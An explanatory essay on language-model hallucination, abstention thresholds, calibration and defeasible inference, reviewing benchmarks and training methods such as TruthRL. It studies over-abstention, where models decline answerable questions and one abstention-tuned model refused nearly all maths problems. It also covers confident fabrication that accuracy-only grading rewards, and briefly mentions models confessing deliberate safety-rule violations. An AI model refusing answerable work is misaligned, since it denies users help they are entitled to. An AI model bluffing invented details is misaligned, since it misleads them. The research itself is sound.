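# Suppressing hallucination in language models without losing useful defeasible inference

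## Hallucination, abstention and defeasible inference

A large language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, which is usually fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or has no basis in the document the model was meant to follow. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best openly available models, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

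Developers can reduce hallucination by training a model to decline when it is unsure or by holding it to what its sources state. Both methods can also suppress useful inferences, because much of what people want from a model is neither certain nor written down anywhere. A doctor who makes a diagnosis from a list of symptoms goes beyond the evidence, and so does anyone who expects a friend to travel after hearing that the friend has booked a flight. Logicians call such inferences defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable now but the reasoner may have to withdraw them after learning more.

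### Two senses of hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the document did not support, whether or not it was true. Once models were answering questions without a source document, many people began to use it for factual errors.

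*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes two senses of hallucination. An output is unfaithful if it is inconsistent with its source, whether or not it is true. It is non-factual if it makes a false claim about the world, regardless of the source.

A claim can be true but unfaithful to its source, or the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but unfaithful, while the faithful answer, "Mars", would be false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar example, in which a passage states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is factually correct but still a hallucination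 when judged against the passage.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reports a manual check of 800 news summaries generated by the model BART. The summaries contained 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items. A reader could infer 1,921 of these directly from the article, and another 55 misreported something in it. The article did not support the remaining 862, of which 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm online. For instance, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary supplied "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Removing every unsupported item would therefore have removed about as many true items as false or unconfirmed ones. BART is now very old, so these proportions are weak evidence about current models.

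Researchers still disagree about which errors to call hallucinations. Bang and colleagues want to reserve the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in front of it, and to treat other errors as problems of factuality. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, they would say it is out of date rather than hallucinating. Their reason is partly practical. Declining to answer prevents invention but adds no knowledge, whereas giving the model fresh documents does add knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction. Kalai and colleagues instead treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

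Liu and colleagues try to define hallucination without taking a side in this dispute. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and when asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should name its reference world (the body of facts that counts as true), the part of that world relevant to the question, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. They add that evaluators should treat "X is likely true" and "X is true" as different claims, a distinction that is easy to forget when grading answers.

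### Abstention and refusal

A model can always avoid a wrong answer by giving none. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as the refusal to answer a query. The survey gives three grounds for abstaining: something is wrong with the question, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

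Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, illustrate the grounds for abstention with matched pairs of prompts. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. A model can answer who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, but not who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, because that novel does not exist. Another pair matches a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

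The lock-picking case differs from the others. The model may be able to explain accurately how to pick a lock, but it declines because the answer could cause harm, and more evidence about locks would not change that decision. Abstention in the narrower sense, which is the useful one for discussing hallucination, means declining because the answer is uncertain or unknown.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety look alike from outside, and they are related inside the model as well. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions: one about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, one about a real but sensitive target, and an answerable twin for each. They ran these through six models and recorded the internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way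 to an output. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activations for the answerable twins from those for the refused questions to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions.

The overlap was stronger in one direction, though. A simple classifier that had learned to tell harmful questions from matched harmless ones also told unanswerable questions from matched answerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the second task was only 58 to 63% accurate on the first, where guessing would give 50%. So the models also distinguish harm from unanswerability, but training that makes a model warier of harm could plausibly make it warier about facts.

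Wen and colleagues use "abstention" broadly in another way. They count expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Here, a hedged answer is worth distinguishing from no answer, because "probably Denver" gives a person a conclusion and a warning about it, while "I don't know" gives them neither.

Abstention also has its own error, over-abstention, which is abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly or that the evidence settles. Itai and colleagues measure it as the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. Some such measure is necessary alongside a count of errors because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

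### Deductive and defeasible inference

In a deductive inference the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. If every passenger on a plane has a ticket, and Ann is a passenger, then Ann has a ticket. Deduction has a property that logicians call monotony or monotonicity: if a set of premises yields a conclusion, every larger set that contains those premises yields it too. In symbols, with Σ for the premises, Σ′ for any further premises and φ for the conclusion:

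If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ.

A deduction is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Extra premises can only narrow down the situations under consideration, so they cannot introduce a counterexample. Whatever else you learn about Ann, her luggage or the weather, the conclusion is true as long as the two premises are true.

In most everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion without overturning the premises behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* entry describes a defeasible argument as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". In the standard example, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so presumably Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion, even though we still accept that Tweety is a bird and that birds fly. Adding a premise has removed a conclusion,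 which monotonicity rules out, so the formal study of such reasoning is called non-monotonic logic.

"Birds fly" is a default, a general rule that holds normally and allows exceptions. Such rules are common in ordinary language, and linguists call the sentences that express them generics. Generics such as "tigers are striped" and "ravens are black" differ from statements about quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* entry points out that one can answer "How many ravens are black?" with "most" or "all", but hardly with "ravens are black". "Birds fly" could still be true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird flightless.

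Listing the exceptions to a default can't replace the default. A rule such as "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, kiwis, birds with broken wings and birds in small boxes" would need an endless list, including exceptions that nobody has met or imagined. Even with a complete list, a reasoner would need to show that none of the exceptions applied to Tweety before concluding that Tweety flies.

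Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) that a machine should not cross the road if a car is coming, but that it cannot be required to prove first that no car is coming. There will usually be no such proof, since even an invisible car built by a mad scientist would have to be ruled out. "We need to represent 'usually'!", Minsky wrote. Adding axioms to a purely deductive system does not help, because a new axiom can add theorems but never remove one.

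People also rely on defaults to interpret what others tell them. John McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986) gives the example of a birdcage. If I hire you to build a cage for my bird and you leave off the top, I don't have to pay, even though I never told you that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and I complain that you wasted money on a top, the judge will side with you because I should have mentioned it. Silence about an exception is some evidence that there is none, at least when a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it.

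When a default conclusion conflicts with an established fact, we keep the fact and withdraw the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) treats this rule as beyond dispute. The entry also counts other kinds of reasoning as defeasible, such as inferring rain from wet streets. Here we use the narrower and now more common sense, which covers only inferences from what normally happens.

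### One booking, three claims

Suppose a model must answer questions from one line in a traveller's file: "Maya booked the 9:40 a.m. flight from Boston to Denver on 3 March." Here, 3 March is the date of the flight. We consider three possible outputs.

The first is that Maya booked a morning flight. The line entails this, given what "9:40 a.m." means.

The second is that she flew to Denver on 3 March. The line does not entail this, because she could have booked the flight and not taken it. But people who book flights normally take them, and nothing in the file suggests that she didn't. The claim is therefore a default conclusion, meaning that the conditions of an accepted default hold and nothing known defeats it. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which Jones is crossing the street and will normally reach the other side, although a truck might hit Jones first.

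The third is that she sat in seat 14C. The line contains nothing about seats, and no general rule justifies inferring that seat from her booking. This is a fabrication, a claim supported neither by the evidence nor by any accepted general rule applied to that evidence.

Now add a second line to the file: "She cancelled on 2 March."

| Claim | Booking alone | Booking and cancellation |
|---|---|---|
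| She booked a morning flight | Entailed | Entailed |
| She flew to Denver on 3 March | Default conclusion | Withdrawn |
| She sat in seat 14C | Fabrication | Fabrication |

Only the second claim changes status. She still booked a morning flight, and the claim about the seat was already unsupported, though the cancellation makes it even less likely.

These labels describe whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Maya may have overslept, which would make the second claim false even though it was a sensible conclusion from the booking. She may also have happened to sit in 14C, which would make the invented claim true. Sorting the claims by truth could therefore reject the good inference and accept the invention. Sorting them by what the source entails would not separate them either, since the booking entails neither. Even Liu and colleagues' proposed scheme, with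 the booking as the entire reference world, would seem to return "unknown" for both.

A hallucination filter that removes every unproved claim will remove both seat 14C and the trip to Denver. The model then cannot say where Maya was on the evening of 3 March, although any competent assistant with the same file would have said she was probably in Denver.

A filter that admits everything plausible keeps Denver, but it also keeps seat 14C, which is an ordinary seat for a passenger to have. In this example, a filter based on probability could reject the seat, which has perhaps a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, but only if the model's estimates were good. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would have been honest, and a seat number is the same kind of detail.

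## Why withholding uncertain answers also withholds correct ones

To filter answers by probability, a developer has to decide how likely an answer must be before the model gives it. The right cutoff depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and can be calculated once we know this. The harder problem is that a model's confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so a cutoff strict enough to remove most errors also removes many correct answers. The studies in this section mostly ask models short factual questions without giving them a source document, so "hallucination" here means a false answer.

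### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t = L/(1 + L). A grader who wants a threshold of t should therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t).

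Take the claim that Maya flew to Denver, and suppose that 85% of people with a booking like hers take the flight.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50 |

In the first two cases a model should say that she flew, but in the third it should abstain. The booking and the default are the same in all three, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Seat 14C has a probability of about 0.01, which is below all three thresholds. So if the probabilities are accurate, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.85 keeps the default conclusion and rejects the fabricated seat number.

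Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use an equivalent scheme that is easier to explain to a model. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores t. If t is 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Some training methods build the same kind of penalty into a model's rewards.

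### What accuracy-only grading rewards

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer to zero. The threshold for answering is then zero too, so a model should answer however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues prove this by noting that if abstaining always scores 0 and some possible answer is correct, then at least one answer has a positive chance of scoring 1, and so has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so they end up selecting models that guess.

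The same researchers reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". WildBench grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but admitting ignorance might earn only 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would earn 5 or 6.

Two older OpenAI models illustrate the incentive. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. With a one-point penalty per error, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

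Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, which put it ahead of o4-mini at 20.2% right. A rough comparison of GPT-5-mini's two runs suggests that its earlier abstentions had prevented errors on about 56% of the questions and withheld right answers on about 6%. Abstaining was worthwhile on questions this hard, but it still withheld more than a quarter of the answers the model could have got right.

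Kalai and colleagues therefore propose what they call an open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. They tested it on SimpleQA with four models at or near the frontier in early 2026. They also had each model use a simple check against hallucination, in which it answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Without a stated rubric, the check had these effects. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

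| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

In every model, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones but still lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

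The result at a penalty of zero is weak evidence about abstention because the researchers changed the procedure there. The rubric required the models never to abstain, so the researchers used the check to have each model choose the better of its two answers instead. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that a second attempt improves accuracy.

Stating the penalty also had a limited effect. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. To follow a threshold, a model needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, and these models were badly overconfident.

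Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts. Their scoring also has no separate category for hedged replies such as "I would guess...", so each counts as either an answer or an abstention.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, for each confidence level p, a share p of the answers with that confidence are right. It discriminates well if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

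Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give an example of a model whose confidence is perfectly calibrated but no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model gets 60% of its answers right and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

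Suppose this model has given 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all of them and a threshold of 0.75 keeps none. No threshold keeps only some of the answers, so removing the 40 wrong ones also removes the 60 right ones.

A score that better separated right answers from wrong ones would withhold fewer right answers for each error removed. Suppose the model instead gives 50 of the answers a confidence of 0.8 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.4, both accurate. The first group has 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the second has 20 right and 30 wrong. The score is still perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is now 0.71. A threshold of 0.75 removes 30 of the 40 errors but also 20 of the 60 right answers. Removing the last 10 errors would also remove the other 40 right answers.

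A model may estimate quite accurately how often it is wrong on a type of question and still be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong. Good calibration therefore doesn't settle whether a model can stop hallucinating without withholding many correct answers.

### How large the utility tax is

Yona and colleagues call the loss of correct answers a "utility tax" and estimate it with a simulation. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, of which 25% were wrong, and drew a confidence score for each. Scores for right answers came from a distribution skewed towards high confidence, scores for wrong answers came from one skewed towards low confidence, and the two overlapped heavily. They chose these distributions to resemble confidence profiles from an earlier study of real models. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss of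 correct answers would come from poor discrimination between right and wrong answers.

The resulting AUROC was 0.71. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would have withheld about 28% of them, and the share withheld fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model starts with 75 right and 25 wrong. After filtering, it has 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered, so about one in eight of its remaining answers is wrong. With the same two distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean withholding over 90% of the right answers. But this figure depends heavily on how the distributions behave at very high confidence, where an artificial curve is least trustworthy.

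Whether 52% is a realistic estimate depends on how well real models distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from published studies of factual question answering, and most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ. The best value for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. The simulated 0.71 is therefore near the bottom of the published range, and a typical tax would probably be between 28% and 52%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are also very old models.

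The two-answer check provides a somewhat newer comparison. If we treat agreement between the two answers as a confidence score with two levels, the results in the table above imply an AUROC of about 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, 0.71 for Grok 4 and 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.5. The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors and 14% of its right answers. For the same reduction in errors, the simulated model would have lost more than a third of its right answers. The simulation therefore looks too pessimistic for some real models, at least when the aim is to remove most errors rather than nearly all of them.

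### Accuracy and abstention in current models

Yona and colleagues also looked at 2025 models' scores on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most of the frontier models answered nearly every question and made many errors. Those that abstained often made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, and no model combined high accuracy with a low error rate. These results are consistent with a utility tax but are weak evidence for it, because the models differ in stored knowledge as well as in how readily they abstain. Measuring the tax directly would require varying the threshold within a single model.

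*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, with questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5.

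Before the latest models came out, different models led in accuracy and net score on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11%. Artificial Analysis defines that rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. These two figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on about 5%, and gave a partial answer or none on the remaining 37%.

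Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points. With a penalty of 3, its score falls to about 2, while Gemini 4 Carbon still scores about 45.

Gemini 4 Carbon's result is much better than the simulated model's 36 right answers with 5 errors. It shows that a current model can keep errors to about 5% of difficult questions and still be useful. But we can't work out its utility tax, because the leaderboard does not record how many of the unanswered 37% it would have got right. Some of that 37% could be over-abstention, or the model could have been wrong on nearly all of it.

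By mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Incentives have also shifted a little since Kalai and colleagues reviewed the main leaderboards. The fifth version of Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Abstaining on a question it can't answer correctly now helps a model's position on at least one prominent leaderboard, though other tests still make up most of the index.

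### Theoretical limits

Several mathematical results set limits on how far developers can reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove one about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They start from an easier task than writing: telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They show that

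err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_c is the rate at which it misclassifies statements on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small. When δ and |V|/|E| are both small, a model that can't tell valid statements from errors must also generate errors.

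The clearest case is an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Assume each such question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. A pretrained model's hallucination rate on these questions is then at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a few terms, but with 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, these total about one percentage point, plus δ.

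These theorems do not make hallucination inevitable in a finished model. A model that always outputs "I don't know" escapes the bound because its δ is large, meaning that it no longer matches the distribution of its training text. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues argue that because models can abstain, hallucinations are not inevitable.

A second group of results concerns what a model gives up by avoiding errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) treat a language as a set of valid outputs that a model must learn from examples. A model is consistent if it never produces anything outside the set, and it has breadth if it can produce the full range of outputs in the set. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs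 or miss part of the valid range.

Both assumptions matter, because a model that only repeats its training text can avoid errors without generalising, and the theorem covers broad classes of languages, not every possible one. The theorem also concerns the whole range of possible outputs, so we can't use it to work out how many benchmark questions a particular model must leave unanswered. Still, the theorem and the simulation support the same main point, that a model can eliminate errors by abstaining only if it also withholds some valid output.

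Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to produce few errors on patterns that recur throughout the training text and many on one-off details. The default "People usually take the flights they book" is a recurring pattern, whereas the seat one passenger had on one morning is a one-off detail that a model may fabricate. So the theory gives no reason to think models will struggle to learn the default.

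### Whether better probes could lower the tax

How many correct answers are withheld along with wrong ones depends on how much information a model contains about its own errors and how much of that information researchers can extract. One way to extract it is with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is true.

Optimists think current probes are too crude. A model that represents which statements are true should be better at predicting text, so training ought to produce such representations. If it does, better methods could raise AUROC well above 0.85 and avoid withholding most of the correct answers that are now lost.

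Yona and colleagues doubt this, because probes that work on one set of questions often fail on another, and models sometimes make errors with high internal confidence. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The training worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but did not carry over to hallucinations. In their view, a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

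This evidence doesn't show that the signal is missing. A probe may fail on new questions because it learned something peculiar to its training set, or because the model represents truth differently in different subjects. Confident errors are harder to reconcile with a detectable signal. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training text, it may represent that falsehood exactly as it represents a fact, leaving a probe nothing to detect. Yona and colleagues allow that the search for better signals "may well ease the tradeoffs", but they doubt that one representation of truth covers the whole range of rare facts.

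A method that only makes a model abstain more will reduce its errors, but it will also withhold right answers, so the model stays on the same curve of errors against right answers. Researchers should therefore report the whole curve and show that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate. They should also test for side effects, since training a model to decline questions about obscure facts can make it avoid questions about common ones.

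Better probes would help least with default conclusions. A probe may reveal that a model has stored a birthday correctly, because the birthday was in its training text. But neither the training text nor Maya's file records whether she boarded her flight, so no probe of the model's activations can settle it. At best, the model can estimate accurately that about 85% of such passengers fly. If 100 travellers have bookings like hers and a developer sets the threshold at 0.9, the model will withhold 85 true conclusions to avoid 15 false ones, however good the probe is. Answering instead that each traveller probably flew would keep all 85 without presenting any as certain.

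## What training for truthfulness has cost in answers and helpfulness

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so the benchmark also scores whether answers are informative. In an example from the instructions for human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), someone asks what happens when you smash a mirror. The answer "7 years of bad luck" is informative but false, while "I am not sure" is truthful but uninformative.

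*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced refusal-aware tuning, an early way of training models to abstain. Researchers identify which training questions the model can already answer, then fine-tune it (train it further on example replies) to answer those and decline the rest. Models trained this way often declined questions they could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces this over-abstention to conflicts in the training data. Two very similar questions can have opposite target replies because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. The model also learns during fine-tuning, so it may come to know the answer to a question whose target reply is still "I don't know".

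Refusal-aware tuning also misses many errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that a model makes when it knows almost nothing about a subject from errors that draw on real associations, such as giving the city where a politician made a career as the politician's birthplace. After being trained to decline 1,000 questions of the first kind and to keep answering 1,000 questions they knew, models declined only about 28% of the questions that led to association errors. Training directly on association errors raised this only to 33%.

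Most newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Each method may improve the tradeoff between errors and right answers, or it may only reduce errors by also reducing right answers. "Hallucination" here means a false answer, except in studies of unanswerable problems, where it means an answer based on an invented premise.

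### A neutral score for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward, which defines the TruthRL method, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training algorithm scores replies to the same question against each other, so the difference between two and three reward values matters most when no reply is right. Suppose the model abstains once and invents an answer once. With two values, both replies get −1 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With three, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. When some replies are right, they score above the abstentions, and training reduces abstention on that question.

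The researchers trained two small open models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar benchmarks. They did this with and without retrieved documents. These are the average percentages of right and wrong answers; the rest are abstentions.

| Model and setting | Original model | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 37.7 right, 54.1 wrong | 52.2 right, 47.7 wrong | 44.4 right, 18.8 wrong |
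| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1 right, 53.1 wrong | 36.7 right, 63.3 wrong | 31.0 right, 20.5 wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B, documents | 38.6 right, 46.5 wrong | 47.9 right, 50.1 wrong | 37.6 right, 14.6 wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | 22.7 right, 61.4 wrong | 28.6 right, 70.6 wrong | 18.6 right, 12.9 wrong |

TruthRL produced 61 to 82% fewer errors than training with the two-valued reward, but also 15 to 35% fewer right answers. It made 61 to 79% fewer errors than the original models, while right answers fell by 1 to 4 points in three settings and rose by nearly 7 in the fourth. The loss of right answers is smaller in the second comparison because the original models had not been trained on these questions. The results with the two-valued reward show that such training also makes a model better at answering them, and TruthRL loses some or all of that gain.

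If we treat answering and abstaining as two levels of confidence, those figures imply an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. This is within the published range for factual questions, so TruthRL probably trains a model to use information it already had about its errors. The calculation is rough because it compares separately trained models, but TruthRL seems to have moved these models to a much more useful point on the ROC curve without shifting the curve much.

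TruthRL clearly improves on refusal-aware tuning. Wei and colleagues built a version of R-Tuning by sampling 256 answers to each training question and making "I don't know" the target reply when all 256 were wrong. Without documents, the resulting Llama model got 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong, while TruthRL got more right and fewer wrong.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents. The share of right answers is calculated from the other two shares.

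| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced errors by only another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1, so a small reward for abstaining can make a model too cautious.

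Abstention training can also damage abilities other than recalling facts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original Llama model got 83.0% right. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the factual questions had already reduced accuracy to 16.3%, so abstention wasn't the only cause. TruthRL avoided the problem, getting 84.6% right and abstaining on 2.7%.

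### Stating a confidence instead of following a threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one model that could serve users with different tolerances for error. They first put a random threshold t in each training prompt and penalised wrong answers by t/(1 − t). But the model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever t was, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Its accuracy was often lower than with ordinary training.

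They then trained the model to state a confidence p with each answer. A separate rule withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold, so the model never has to interpret the threshold itself. For a given t, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 2t − 1, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Averaging this over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the training reward

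R = 2pv − p²,

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The model loses nothing from the last term when p = q, so it does best by stating its confidence accurately. Its reward also rises with q, so it still gains by getting answers right.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. They compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone.

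| Test | Right answers: correctness reward, confidence reward | AUROC: correctness reward, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | 36.1%, 39.5% | 0.786, 0.902 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.5%, 75.5% | 0.877, 0.955 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.8%, 62.1% | 0.886, 0.951 |

BeyondAIME has only 100 problems and the AIME sets are even smaller, so the differences in accuracy may be due to chance. But AUROC rose on all three tests, with no sign of a loss in accuracy. This improves the tradeoff, because a user who sets a threshold should lose fewer right answers for each error removed.

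The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions. Training only on mathematics raised the model's AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.56 to 0.70. That is a substantial gain, but 0.70 is at the low end of the published range, and the model got only 5.8% of the questions right.

Wu and colleagues also report that withholding low-confidence answers on BeyondAIME improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more for their small model than for GPT-5. That comparison can mislead, because a model can be good at identifying its mistakes and still make far more of them than another model. GPT-5 got 68% of the problems right, while the small model got under 40%.

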